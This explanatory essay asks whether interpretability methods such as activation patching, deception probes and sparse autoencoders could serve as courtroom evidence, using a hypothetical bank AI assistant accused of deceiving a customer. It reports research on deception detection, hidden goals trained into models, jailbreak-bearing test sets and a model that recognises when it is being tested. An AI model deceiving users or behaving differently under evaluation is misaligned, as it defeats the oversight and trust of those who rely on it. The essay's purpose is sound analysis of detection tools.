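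This example is weaker than it seems, because the formula for patching requires a direction of length one, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. Rescaling it to length one gives an output of exactly 5, so the apparent illusion vanishes, contrary to a footnote in which Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make it larger. The critics' illusory direction in this network also passes the test once its readable part has length one, because a network with a single output reads only one direction. The network is therefore too small to show whether the test works, and anyone who knows linear algebra can check this without having used DAS.

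The developers' more general point, which does not depend on the example, is that activations naturally vary in ways that do not affect later layers, so even a correct direction may include a large part that has no effect. Finding such a part is a reason to investigate further, but it does not prove that the direction is wrong.

Wu and colleagues also thought the evidence from real models was weak. The patch in GPT-2's block of neurons changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They were used to figures around 85% in their own work and regarded 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They also objected that the measure Makelov and colleagues preferred can show a large effect when the answer stays the same. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the model's preference for that name, but a user would see no difference.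 Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that several parts of a model often contribute to one answer, so a part that supplies half of the preference matters even if it can't change the answer by itself.

A second experiment had made GPT-2 XL, a larger version, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues objected that the critics had trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. That criticism seems right, because a direction found this way may represent only "give the other answer", and DAS is supposed to be trained on many examples and tested on new ones.

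The two sides disagree less about the model than their titles suggest. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with names and got almost the same numbers, about 70% in the main channel and 4% in the block of neurons. Neither side thinks GPT-2 normally keeps track of the names in that block. They disagree about whether a direction that the model doesn't normally use, but that changes the output when patched, is a false explanation or a real feature of the network, and about how often such directions occur in practice. Makelov and colleagues admit that the labels "disconnected" and "dormant" are artificial in the small network, because describing its activations along different axes could swap the roles.

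A judge could accept both positions. The direction can control the output, but it would be misleading to testify that the model uses it to reach its answers. Later research has supported this distinction. Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that many kinds of patching push a model into states it does not reach by itself, and that the harm depends on what the researcher claims to have shown. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) builds cases in which the truth is known and uses them to score methods for detecting misleading patches.

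Makelov and Lange did the work through MATS, a training programme, and Nanda was already a prominent user of patching. They published their critique only about eight months after DAS appeared. They used the general method but had not developed DAS, and its developers disputed the finding. The exchange was still friendly, and each side thanked or praised the other. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) lists the critique's ICLR 2024 version with a fourth author, Atticus Geiger, who had helped develop DAS and co-written the reply.

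### Dead salmon and random networks

Each of the three illusions came from omitting a comparison, whether with a random network, another collection of texts or a patch of the whole block. Brain-imaging researchers had learned a similar lesson in 2009, when Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal matched the emotions, because it tested a great many places without correcting for chance matches. At the usual 5% threshold, a scan divided into 10,000 places would give about 500 matches by chance.

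Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that AI researchers often make a comparable mistake. They gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT with random weights. This network had learned nothing, but some of its activations matched whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted the answer better than guessing. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the chance matches but not the probe's success, because random layers scramble words in a consistent way. A probe can still learn that whatever "terrible" turns into usually appears in a bad review. Other researchers have reported that SAEs and methods that trace causes also produce plausible explanations of random networks.

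The remedy that Méloux and colleagues propose is to run the entire analysis again on randomized copies of the model. If *B* is the number of copies and *k* is the number that score at least as well as the real model, then

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

A small *p* means that a network without the relevant training would rarely do so well. Suppose the bank's expert makes 100 randomized copies of the AI assistant and trains a deception probe on each. If three probes do as well as the original, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. If 40 do, *p* is about 0.41, and the original probe's performance may depend on the wording of the conversation rather than on anything the assistant learned.

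The researchers tried the test on three kinds of probe, using 100 random networks for each. For film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small model called Pythia. Much of this information was already in the numbers that represent each word before the model processes them. Probes on the model's last layers still did clearly better than probes on randomized layers, so training had added something.

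Passing the test is fairly weak evidence for an explanation, as Méloux and colleagues point out, because several incompatible explanations may all pass. In their example, a network copies its input to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. One researcher could remove B and find that A explains the output perfectly, while another removes A and concludes the same about B. Further experiments that change A and B separately would show that the network uses both, but in a large model nobody knows in advance which experiments to run.

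The test also guards against false positives, but the bank's expert reports that a probe found nothing, so the relevant error is missed deception. Beating 100 random networks would show that the probe detects something real, but the court would still need to know how many deceptive answers it misses.

Some researchers have since run similar checks. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve equations from physics, compares each one with untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations. It rejects a simpler check, shuffling the data, because every smooth pattern would have passed. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) searches for a direction that affects how a model explains itself, then repeats the search with shuffled labels. The direction found with shuffled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, which the paper reports as a failure of its own result. But *Rigorous Interpretation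 Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that many current explanations of models still aren't specific enough to disprove. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for guidelines that researchers would develop by continuously reviewing each other's work.

Méloux and colleagues also belong to the wider field, since they work partly in a university laboratory in Grenoble and had published on interpretability before. They credit others with the basic idea. Language researchers were comparing probes with random networks by 2018, about two years after probing became common, but no one proposed the comparison as a general rule for another seven years. Progress in brain imaging was not much quicker. In 2016, seven years after the salmon study, another group showed that widely used procedures were still producing too many false positives.

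### Who found the faults

| Fault | Who found it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps that hardly change when the weights are random | Neighbouring researchers, one of whom had developed a related method (Adebayo and colleagues) | Nearly four years after guided backpropagation, with a partial warning after two |
| Neurons whose meaning depends on the texts | Users, in their own experiment (Bolukbasi and colleagues) | Two and a half years after BERT, and at least seven after similar work on images |
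| Patches that work through a dormant direction | Users of patching who had not developed DAS (Makelov and colleagues) | About eight months after DAS |
| Probes that succeed on random networks | Neighbouring language researchers, with a general test later from Méloux and colleagues | About two years for the first finding, and nine for the general test |

People within machine learning found all of these faults. That counts in favour of the practitioners, or at least of people close to them. The critics needed to know which layer to randomize or which part of a direction could affect later layers, and a court that excluded everyone with a career in interpretability would have excluded most of these critics. Their work also shows that researchers can publish damaging results about popular interpretability methods without having to leave the field.

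The table is less favourable to the developers. None of them was the first to publish the fault, and in two cases they disputed it. This doesn't mean they argued in bad faith. Wu and colleagues were right about the Eiffel Tower experiment, and Sundararajan and Taly pointed out something that the pictures left out. But if a court had asked only the developers of DAS about DAS, it would have heard their defence without the criticism. The researchers who knew enough to find the problem and had less at stake were mostly users of the methods and researchers in related areas, as in the dispute over attention.

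Four cases can't show how well the field catches its own errors. They are famous because someone found the fault, so they can't tell us how many faults remain undetected. The cases also come from the field's own literature, so the sample could easily miss a statistician's objection in a court file or a trade journal. The dates are uncertain too, because it is debatable whether to start counting from the first saliency map or from guided backpropagation, and whether a partial warning counts as a discovery.

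The delays still matter to a judge. In early 2016, practitioners could have testified sincerely that they accepted guided backpropagation and knew of no serious fault in it. A court can't wait four years for every new method, but it can ask whether anyone has run the obvious comparisons. Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network using existing technology, and Bolukbasi and colleagues only had to test more sentences. If nobody has made such a comparison for the bank's probe, the absence of known faults is very weak evidence that the probe is reliable.

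A better measure of self-policing would need two groups to search the same published results for faults independently. Suppose practitioners find 12 faults, outside assessors find 10, and six are on both lists. The practitioners have caught six of the assessors' ten, or 60%. If they also caught 60% of all the faults, there are about 20 in total, and both groups missed about four. The true number would be higher if some faults are hard for everyone to see, for instance because both groups share a mistaken assumption.

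## The 2025 retreat from sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

In March 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it would give lower priority to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It had spent much of the previous year on SAEs and released a free collection of them, Gemma Scope, for the company's Gemma 2 models. Hendrycks and Hiscott soon cited the decision in their case against mechanistic interpretability, and the lawyer for the bank's customer could do the same. If the bank's expert testifies that a "deception" latent stayed at zero, the lawyer can ask why a leading group has turned away from the method. The judge would then have to decide whether the field no longer accepts SAEs or one team has simply changed its plans.

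### How an SAE learns its dictionary

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the model's activations *h* into a list of strengths *f*, one for each latent:

*f* = σ(*Eh* + *a*)

Here *E* is a table of learned weights, *a* is a list of learned constants, and σ changes any negative result to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations from the strengths:

*ĥ* = *Df* + *c*

Each column of *D* is the direction of one latent, and *c* is another list of constants. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible:

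loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term is the approximation error. The second is the penalty on the strengths, and the researcher chooses λ to set its weight.

Suppose a model had only two activations, *h* = (3, 4), and the dictionary contained the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could rebuild *h* exactly with strengths of 3 on (1, 0) and 4 on (0, 1), for a total of 7, or with a strength of 5 on (0.6, 0.8) alone. Training favours the single latent because 5 is less than 7. That is the right answer if the model has one concept in that direction. But the loss doesn't depend on which concepts the model uses, so training still favours the single latent if the model has two separate concepts that often occur together in these proportions.

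The penalty also distorts the strengths. With a strength of *f* on (0.6, 0.8), the loss is (5 − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is smallest when *f* = 5 − λ/2. If λ is 1, the SAE gives a strength of 4.5 instead of 5. Newer designs avoid this by limiting how many latents are active rather than how strong they are. Gemma Scope's SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, while TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the strongest latents and set the rest to zero.

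### The test on harmful requests

Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model to compare with an SAE's dictionary. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind therefore looked for a practical task on which SAEs might beat simpler tools. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B and counted a request as harmful whether or not the model refused it.

The team trained probes on 4,046 examples, used 1,014 similar ones for validation, and then tested the probes on 3,850 "out of distribution" examples, meaning examples from different sources than the training data. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, which is extra text meant to get past a model's safeguards. The jailbreaks in the final test did not appear in the training data. The test also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to put a dangerous-sounding text into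 capital letters without acting on it.

The team measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. Linear probes on the ordinary activations scored 1.0 on the training and validation examples and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones, where they misranked about one pair in a thousand.

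For comparison, the team trained probes on SAE latents, using either the best single latent or a set of up to 50. Probes with five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar requests but lost more accuracy than the linear probes on unfamiliar ones. The team had expected the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a probe with only a few meaningful inputs should have less chance to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

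The team wondered whether the SAEs had failed because it had trained them on general text, the problem Sharkey and colleagues described with refusal latents. It trained them further on chat conversations, and the results improved but did not catch up. Even a linear probe did worse on the activations the SAEs rebuilt than on the original activations, so the approximation had lost some information. The probe's score on unfamiliar data fell by 0.048 with the first SAEs and 0.039 with the retrained ones.

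SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. The team looked at the data and found that only the harmless set contained questions. It removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, which also benefited the linear probes. The team thought it could probably have found these differences by simpler means, given more time.

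The 0.999 result on harmful requests is not evidence for the bank's own linear probe. A request is harmful because of what the user wants, which is mostly in the text. Whether the bank's assistant deceived its customer depends on what information about the fee the model represented internally, which the conversation may not show at all.

### Why the team changed course

Smith and colleagues described the probing results as "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". Other groups had got poor results using SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them. Apollo Research had tried SAE probes on deceptive behaviour, the subject of the bank's case, and linear probes had performed better there too. The few clear successes mostly involved simple concepts or contrived tasks. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a great advance, researchers should have found good uses for them more easily.

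The Google DeepMind team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability soon and might never do so, and that the field had probably invested too much in them. It planned to work instead on comparing models with each other, on models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and on models that reason at length before answering.

But the team wrote that "this is not a statement that we think SAEs are useless". It still recommended them for investigating unexplained behaviour, and thought research on their basic faults was worthwhile. It couldn't say which faults were permanent. For example, the harmful-request probes might have failed because the SAEs had not learned the concept of harmful intent, or because the model has no single concept of it for an SAE to learn.

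The DeepMind team found SAEs worse than linear probes at one important task, and it gave up the hope that SAEs would reveal a model's true concepts with a little more work. It did not reject SAEs altogether, so a lawyer would be wrong to tell the court that it did.

### Marks and Nanda on what the test showed

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, welcomed the experiments but disagreed about what they had tested. In a discussion with Nanda, he argued that even with a flawless SAE, whose latents matched every concept in the model, a probe restricted to a few latents might not generalize to unfamiliar data better than an ordinary linear probe. On this view, the DeepMind team had tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, a question that isn't specific to SAEs.

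Nanda replied that detecting harmful intent was a task people cared about, so it counted against SAEs if linear probes could do it and SAEs couldn't. Nanda would have accepted slightly worse results from SAEs, but thought a large gap meant they had not found the right concepts. The team also changed direction because of the other failures and because of faults in the SAEs themselves. Team members disagreed about how much the probing result should count.

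Marks accepted poor approximation and vague latents as evidence against SAEs. But when a simple method beat an SAE at some task, he thought this usually meant that the task needed less interpretability than people had supposed. He did not count a linear probe as interpretability if the researcher only used its score and never studied the direction it learned.

This distinction affects who should judge the bank's evidence. The expert uses the linear probe as a classifier, so by Marks's definition its success does not depend on mechanistic interpretability, and ordinary machine learning researchers are well placed to assess it. The expert's reading of the "deception" latent does depend on the SAE having found a meaningful concept, so a court could accept the probe without accepting that reading.

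Marks also proposed a fairer test, in which a person reads the latents' labels and decides which latents a classifier may use. He and others had done this with a classifier that predicted people's occupations from their biographies and had learned to rely on gender. They removed the latents related to gender, without needing examples that separated gender from occupation. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks conceded that this made the task less impressive, but still thought the approach could help when nobody can collect examples that separate the two factors.

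Marks is right that the experiment can't settle whether SAE latents match a model's concepts, but Nanda's point matters more for the bank because the expert is using a latent as a detector. A court can judge a detector by its performance without deciding whether the theory behind it is true.

The discussion also showed that researchers had accepted different claims about SAEs. Another member of the DeepMind team had come to see SAEs as similar to clustering, a family of methods for sorting data into groups that need not be real categories. Marks said he had always treated them that way. He agreed that researchers who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts did have "a big update to make". A poll before March 2025 might have counted both kinds of researcher as accepting SAEs.

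### Comparisons with simpler methods

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE probes on 113 classification tasks, from recognizing front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They wanted to know whether adding SAE probes would help a researcher who already had five ordinary methods. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and then measured its performance on new examples. They picked SAE probes on 14 tasks, but average performance fell slightly when SAE probes were among the options.

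The result was no better when the researchers used fewer training examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, or deliberately mislabelled some of the data. On eight tasks with changed data, such as sentences translated into another language, ordinary linear probes usually did better than SAE probes. SAE latents revealed mistakes in the datasets, but simpler methods revealed similar ones. The version published at ICML in July 2025 states that SAEs may still be useful for other tasks.

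Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both this study and DeepMind's, so a court should not treat the two as independent evidence of the community's opinion. The overlap does not weaken the study's measurements, which cover far more tasks than DeepMind's single experiment, but it means that fewer people had changed their minds than a court would infer from counting papers.

A different group tested both detection and steering, which means changing a model's activations so that a chosen concept appears in its answers. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it. A language model graded the steered answers from 0 to 2 on whether they included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades,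 which is zero if any of them is zero. These were the average results:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latent with its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not tested |
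| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The first row is the most worrying for the bank, because its expert also relied on a latent's label. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and used examples to choose the latent that best detected each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. So much of the problem was in the labels, which a language model had written. But counting words, without looking inside the model, did almost as well as the better-chosen latents, so many of the concepts must have been identifiable from the passages' words alone.

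Linear probes, however, were worse than SAEs at steering. The team, which included Potts and several others who had defended DAS, also had a competing method to promote. That method scored 0.543 for steering, well ahead of the SAEs. But prompting, on which no interpretability researcher's career depends, beat both.

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal. They chose and labelled latents using posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They kept latents that were active on most posts with a given tag and few other posts, and that also seemed able to influence the model's output. Steering with these latents worked nearly as well as LoRA, a way of retraining a model that takes little compute, but not as well as prompting.

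Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, up to 50 at a time, and set the steering strength separately for each one. Their result shows that Gemma Scope contains some good latents, but not that a latent for any given concept will be good. It also depended on labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary. The bank's expert could still use the approach by checking the "deception" latent against labelled conversations, then strengthening it to see whether the model began to deceive people.

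### SAEs on random networks and invented data

Researchers often judge an SAE by how easily they can explain its latents. A language model reads the texts that activate a latent and writes an explanation. A language model then uses the explanation to predict where the latent is active. A high score for these predictions seems to show that the latent has a clear meaning.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied to SAEs the check that Adebayo and colleagues had used on saliency maps. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models of several sizes and on copies with random weights. In many cases the two sets of latents got similar automated interpretability scores, especially in the larger models. The scores fell almost to chance only in a separate control that kept the trained model but replaced each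 word's input with new random noise every time the word appeared.

Each latent in a random network tended to respond to a single word or a handful of words, while latents in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range, as they should if they represent more abstract ideas. The usual score did not capture this difference. The bank's "deception" label could therefore score highly even if the latent just responds to words such as "lie" and "trick", which a dishonest answer about a fee would be unlikely to contain. Heap and colleagues recommended random networks as a routine comparison and did not conclude that SAEs find nothing.

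In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues invented a list of concepts because no true list was available. They created 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 activations and added about 20 of them together to make each example. Some directions appeared far more often than others, as concepts do in real text. The SAEs had 3,200 latents, enough for every direction.

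All four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, which researchers would usually consider fairly good. Yet three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, and TopK, the best, recovered 43%. They found the most common directions and missed nearly all the rare ones. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three still found almost none. TopK's success shows that the directions could be recovered from the data, so the data doesn't explain why the other designs failed. Concepts in real models may be arranged less randomly than in this test, which could raise or lower the percentages.

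Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real models while holding some of the SAEs' parts at or near random values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for explanation, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.69 compared with 0.72 when used as probes. In tests of editing the model's knowledge, they scored slightly higher than normal SAEs, 0.73 compared with 0.72.

One of these comparisons is less damaging to SAEs than it looks. It let each latent's direction move away from its random starting point as long as the cosine similarity between the two stayed at 0.8 or more. That allows an angle of about 37 degrees, so a direction that started orthogonal to a concept could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with it (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). An SAE trained this way could still learn quite a lot. The experiment is stronger evidence that the usual scores can't distinguish a good dictionary from a mediocre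 one than it is that normal SAEs are no better than random.

### Where SAEs still help

SAEs have done best when researchers did not know what they were looking for. In his December 2025 talk, Nanda called them "actually pretty great" for suggesting explanations that nobody had expected, though they did worse than simpler tools when the concept was already known. A probe needs labelled examples, so someone has to think of the concept first, while an SAE may turn up one that nobody thought to label.

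Anthropic tested this kind of discovery in an auditing game. Researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who did not know the goal tried to find it. SAEs could help find it, which is good evidence because the organisers knew the answer. But Marks acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning also worked well.

In another Anthropic study, SAE probes had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology. The probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, which helped when the relevant details were scattered through it. Smith and colleagues found little benefit from this in their experiment, perhaps because Gemma had already combined the relevant information near the end of the request. SAEs also beat other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a compact code for searching text, when labelled examples were scarce. Smith and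 colleagues considered regular expressions a fairly easy concept for an SAE to capture.

In December 2025 DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a new collection of SAEs and related tools for its Gemma 3 models, so it had not abandoned the technology either. It may have thought SAEs deserved less of its own research time but were still useful enough to give to others.

The successes don't help the bank's expert much. The expert already knew which concept to look for and used the latent to detect it, a kind of task at which SAEs usually do worse than other methods. An SAE might help the customer's lawyer more, by showing which other latents were active when the assistant gave the wrong answer. Those leads would need further tests before an expert could present them as evidence.

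### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

By the end of 2025, the disagreement had widened from SAEs to the purpose of interpretability. Nanda's team adopted what it called pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers start with a problem that matters for safety, choose a task on which they can measure progress with today's models, and try simple methods before complicated ones.

Nanda's favourite example came from Anthropic. Its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour in safety tests, but had become much better at recognizing when it was being tested. Researchers took the activations for a prompt about being tested, subtracted those for a prompt about talking to a real user, and removed the resulting direction from the model's activations. The model then behaved less as if it were in a test, and the researchers could go back to looking for misbehaviour without understanding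 most of what the model was doing.

Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had led the work on the GPT-4 SAE with 16 million latents, defended the older goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he described as a personal opinion, he compared pragmatic methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works. He argued that someone who doesn't know why a fix worked can't tell when it will stop working, and that future AI may be very different from current models.

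Gao's evidence was OpenAI's research on circuit sparsity, in which researchers train new models to be easier to understand. A 2022 explanation of how GPT-2 Small picks "Mary" in sentences about Mary and John involved more than two dozen components with 64 channels each. Gao's group could explain behaviour of similar complexity in its own models with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But building a new model is closer to Rudin's advice than to interpreting an existing one. Gao thought researchers could probably extend the technique to existing models, but that would come too late for a judge who has to rule on the bank's assistant now.

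He also conceded that every existing interpretability technique scored "precisely zero" on the strictest measures researchers could devise. A critic replied that full understanding was probably impossible because no person could grasp all the detail in a large model. The critic still wanted the research to continue, and Gao praised open-ended exploration, so their disagreement was more about what researchers should promise than what should be funded. Researchers were still holding workshops on the ambitious programme in 2026.

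Companies have not settled on one method. Anthropic uses simple directions like the one in the Sonnet tests, but has also developed circuit tracing, which maps how a model reached an answer. It uses cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate the computation between layers. Gao regards circuit tracing as less rigorous than circuit sparsity but easier to apply to the largest models. Goodfire has used SAEs on language models and on a model of DNA, according to Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview with Goodfire's chief executive. In *Intentional Design*, the company says it aims to use interpretability to guide how models learn. Goodfire sells this work, so its confidence is weaker evidence of acceptance than Gao's admission about the strictest measures.

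### Firearms matching and lapsed acceptance

Courts have previously had to decide whether scientists still accept a method after serious criticism. In *People v. Azcona* (2020), the California Court of Appeal considered a series of shootings in Salinas. A firearms examiner had compared the marks on cartridge casings from two scenes and testified that the same gun had fired them "to the practical exclusion of all other guns". Before trial, the examiner had put the chance of a mistake at one in billions, but then admitted having no numbers to support this.

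The defence relied on three reports by national scientific bodies, published in 2008, 2009 and 2016, which had found that examiners' judgments were subjective and that nobody had properly established the error rate. A research scientist testified in support. The examiner knew about the reports but thought the people who wrote them were not qualified to examine firearms.

The court called the criticism legitimate and credible but refused to exclude firearms matching. Both sides had assumed that courts had accepted the method in the past, so the defendant had to prove that a "clear majority" of the relevant scientific community now rejected it. The defendant had not even established who belonged to that community. The judges still reversed three convictions, mainly because the trial judge had let the examiner claim near-certainty and tell the jury that supervisors agreed.

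Presiding Justice Greenwood agreed with the result but thought the majority had asked too much. In her view, a defendant only had to show a material change in scientific opinion, and three reports by dozens of scientists from several fields were enough. She also said she knew of no published California decision accepting casing comparison in the first place.

Greenwood has the better argument. Scientists rarely vote on old methods, and many move on without announcing a change of mind. If a court waits until most of a field has formally rejected a method, the method can remain admissible for years after informed support has disappeared. The majority's rule is particularly hard on defendants if practitioners make up most of the community, because practitioners are the least likely to reject the method.

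Other courts have since taken different approaches. A second California appeals court followed the limits on testimony in *People v. Tidd* (2024) but left the question of general acceptance open. It compared an examiner who cited only training and experience to a palm reader. Because the method had no fixed standard for a match, the prosecution had to show that this particular examiner could get the right answer, much as it would for a tracking dog. A New York judge decided in *People v Ross* that firearms examiners and outside scientists together made up the relevant community, and allowed only the testimony on which the two groups broadly agreed. Gutierrez, in the *Hastings Law Journal*, counts at least eight judges who have found that firearms examination lacks general acceptance.

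The customer's lawyer would have an easier task than Azcona's, because no court appears to have accepted SAEs and so there is no earlier ruling to overturn. The bank would have to prove that scientists accept SAEs now, and DeepMind's announcement would be part of the evidence about whether they ever did.

The source of the criticism also differs. The firearms reports came largely from outsiders, whom examiners could dismiss as unqualified. Nobody could call Smith and colleagues unqualified, since they had built one of the most widely used SAE collections. Their doubts deserve more weight because of that experience and because they had little to gain by criticizing their own work. But the firearms reports directly addressed whether examiners reached the right answer, while the DeepMind team was mostly asking whether SAEs were worth more of its time.

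### A change of plans or a finding of unreliability

A laboratory can have good reasons to stop working on a reliable method. Suppose an SAE latent caught 95% of deceptive answers and a linear probe caught 99% at a fraction of the cost. A company would sensibly drop the SAE, but a court could still learn something from the latent. Researchers may also put more money into an unreliable method because they hope to fix it. The number of groups working on SAEs is therefore a poor measure of whether SAEs are reliable.

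DeepMind withdrew its researchers' time from SAEs and gave up its earlier optimism about them, but its decision did not bind other groups. Marks disagreed at once, Anthropic continued to use relatives of SAEs, and Jørgensen and Hansen were still improving the labels more than a year later. The Acoustical Society's speech section had spoken for its field when it voted on voiceprints, but no professional body did so for interpretability. A judge who said in late 2026 that interpretability researchers had rejected SAEs would overstate the evidence.

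The judge would still have good reason to exclude the bank's latent, based on the experiments rather than the announcement. The experiments suggest that labels are often wrong and that SAEs tend to miss rare concepts. Deception about bank fees is probably rare in any SAE's training text, and a latent that doesn't cover it will stay at zero whether or not the assistant is honest.

Suppose the chance that the latent covers this kind of deception is 43%, the best recovery rate in the invented data with common and rare directions. Suppose also that, if it does, it catches 80% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. The latent would then stay at zero for about 66% of deceptive answers (1 − 0.43 × 0.8) and more than 99% of honest ones. A judge who initially put the chance of deception at 50% should lower it only to about 40% after seeing a zero. With a recovery rate of 9%, the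 chance would fall only to about 48%. Nobody knows the right rate for the bank's SAE, and the expert would have to measure it before the zero could be more than weak evidence of honesty.

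## What is accepted, and how acceptance could be measured

A court has to decide what accepting a method means before it can count who accepts it. An SAE researcher who said in early 2025 that they accepted the method could have meant that SAEs list a model's true concepts, or only that they sort activations into useful groups. In *Frye*, Van Orsdel wrote that "the thing from which the deduction is made" must have general acceptance. He did not explain how specifically a judge should describe this thing, though the description can decide the case.

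Cole illustrates the problem with the lie detector. Scientists might agree that it helps police get confessions, or that it catches some lies, and still doubt that it is highly accurate. They might also accept that an examiner can match a complete set of ten fingerprints without accepting that an examiner can match one partial print from a crime scene. A lawyer can therefore raise or lower the level of acceptance by rewording the claim. Cole proposes measuring acceptance of the claim that the witness intends to make. For fingerprint examiners in 2008 this was a strong claim, since their professional guidelines let them incriminate someone only by ruling out every other possible source of the print.

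Prosecutors often defended a different claim, that everyone's fingerprints are unique. Cole objects that uniqueness does not show that examiners match prints correctly. Nearly everyone's face is different too, but eyewitnesses still sometimes pick out the wrong person.

The bank's expert could make the same substitution. If asked whether scientists accept that the probe can recognize an honest answer, the expert might cite papers showing that language models represent many concepts as directions. Researchers could agree with all of those papers and still not trust the probe.

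### A ladder of claims for one probe

A bold claim, such as "X causes Y", tends to win less agreement than a modest one, such as that someone has observed a correlation between the two, as the sociologist Evans (2022), in *The Consensus Rule*, points out. The claims behind the bank's probe run from modest to bold in the same way:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Who can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's activations carry information about deception | A probe that does better on the real model than on randomized copies | Most machine learning researchers, and neuroscientists who decode brain scans |
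| The probe detects deception in test conversations | Results on conversations that the expert kept out of training | Machine learning researchers and statisticians |
| It also works on new kinds of conversation and on other models | Blind tests on both | Practitioners, and researchers who study why classifiers fail on unfamiliar data |
| A low score rules out deception | A miss rate close to zero for this kind of deception | No single field |

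The first claim is weak. A model computes its activations from the text, so they will carry information about almost anything the text makes obvious, such as whether the conversation is about banking.

For the second claim, a good overall score can be misleading. Suppose 95 of 100 deceptive test answers score higher than every honest answer, while the other five score lower than every honest answer. The AUROC is 0.95, but with this probe a low score like the bank's 0.04 might be a reason for suspicion, so a statistician would ask to see the individual scores.

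The bank needs the fourth claim, which is much harder to support. Suppose a judge puts the chance of deception at 50% and wants a low score to reduce it to 1%. If the probe wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, it can miss no more than 1% of deceptive ones. To be 95% confident of this, testers would need about 300 deceptive conversations with no misses, because a probe that missed 1% would have a 5% chance of catching all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). To make the conversations realistic, the testers would need help from people who build probes, train models to deceive or study lying.

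Long experience with the probe would not settle the fourth claim either. Cole argues that fingerprint examiners can't learn their error rate from casework because nobody knows the right answers. A proper validation study would test the examiners, and their confidence is no substitute for its result. Similarly, an expert who had run the probe on a million real conversations couldn't learn its error rate from them if nobody knew which customers the model had deceived.

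### New versions of a model

The third claim includes other models, and AI companies replace their models often. Karnow asks whether a consensus that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was reliable would have applied to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and calls changes that produce a materially different AI "speciation". Scientists would probably disagree about when speciation had happened, and new versions might appear faster than they could settle the disagreement.

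Karnow is discussing opinions that an AI system produces, but a probe depends even more directly on the model's version. Its weights *w* fit the activations at one layer of one model. After retraining, the same position in the list of activations may carry different information. If the new model has 5,000 activations at that layer instead of 4,000, *w·h* is undefined and the expert has to train a new probe. Scientists could accept a procedure that covers several versions, including how to collect the training passages, choose the layer and set the threshold, but that would not mean they accept every probe made with it.

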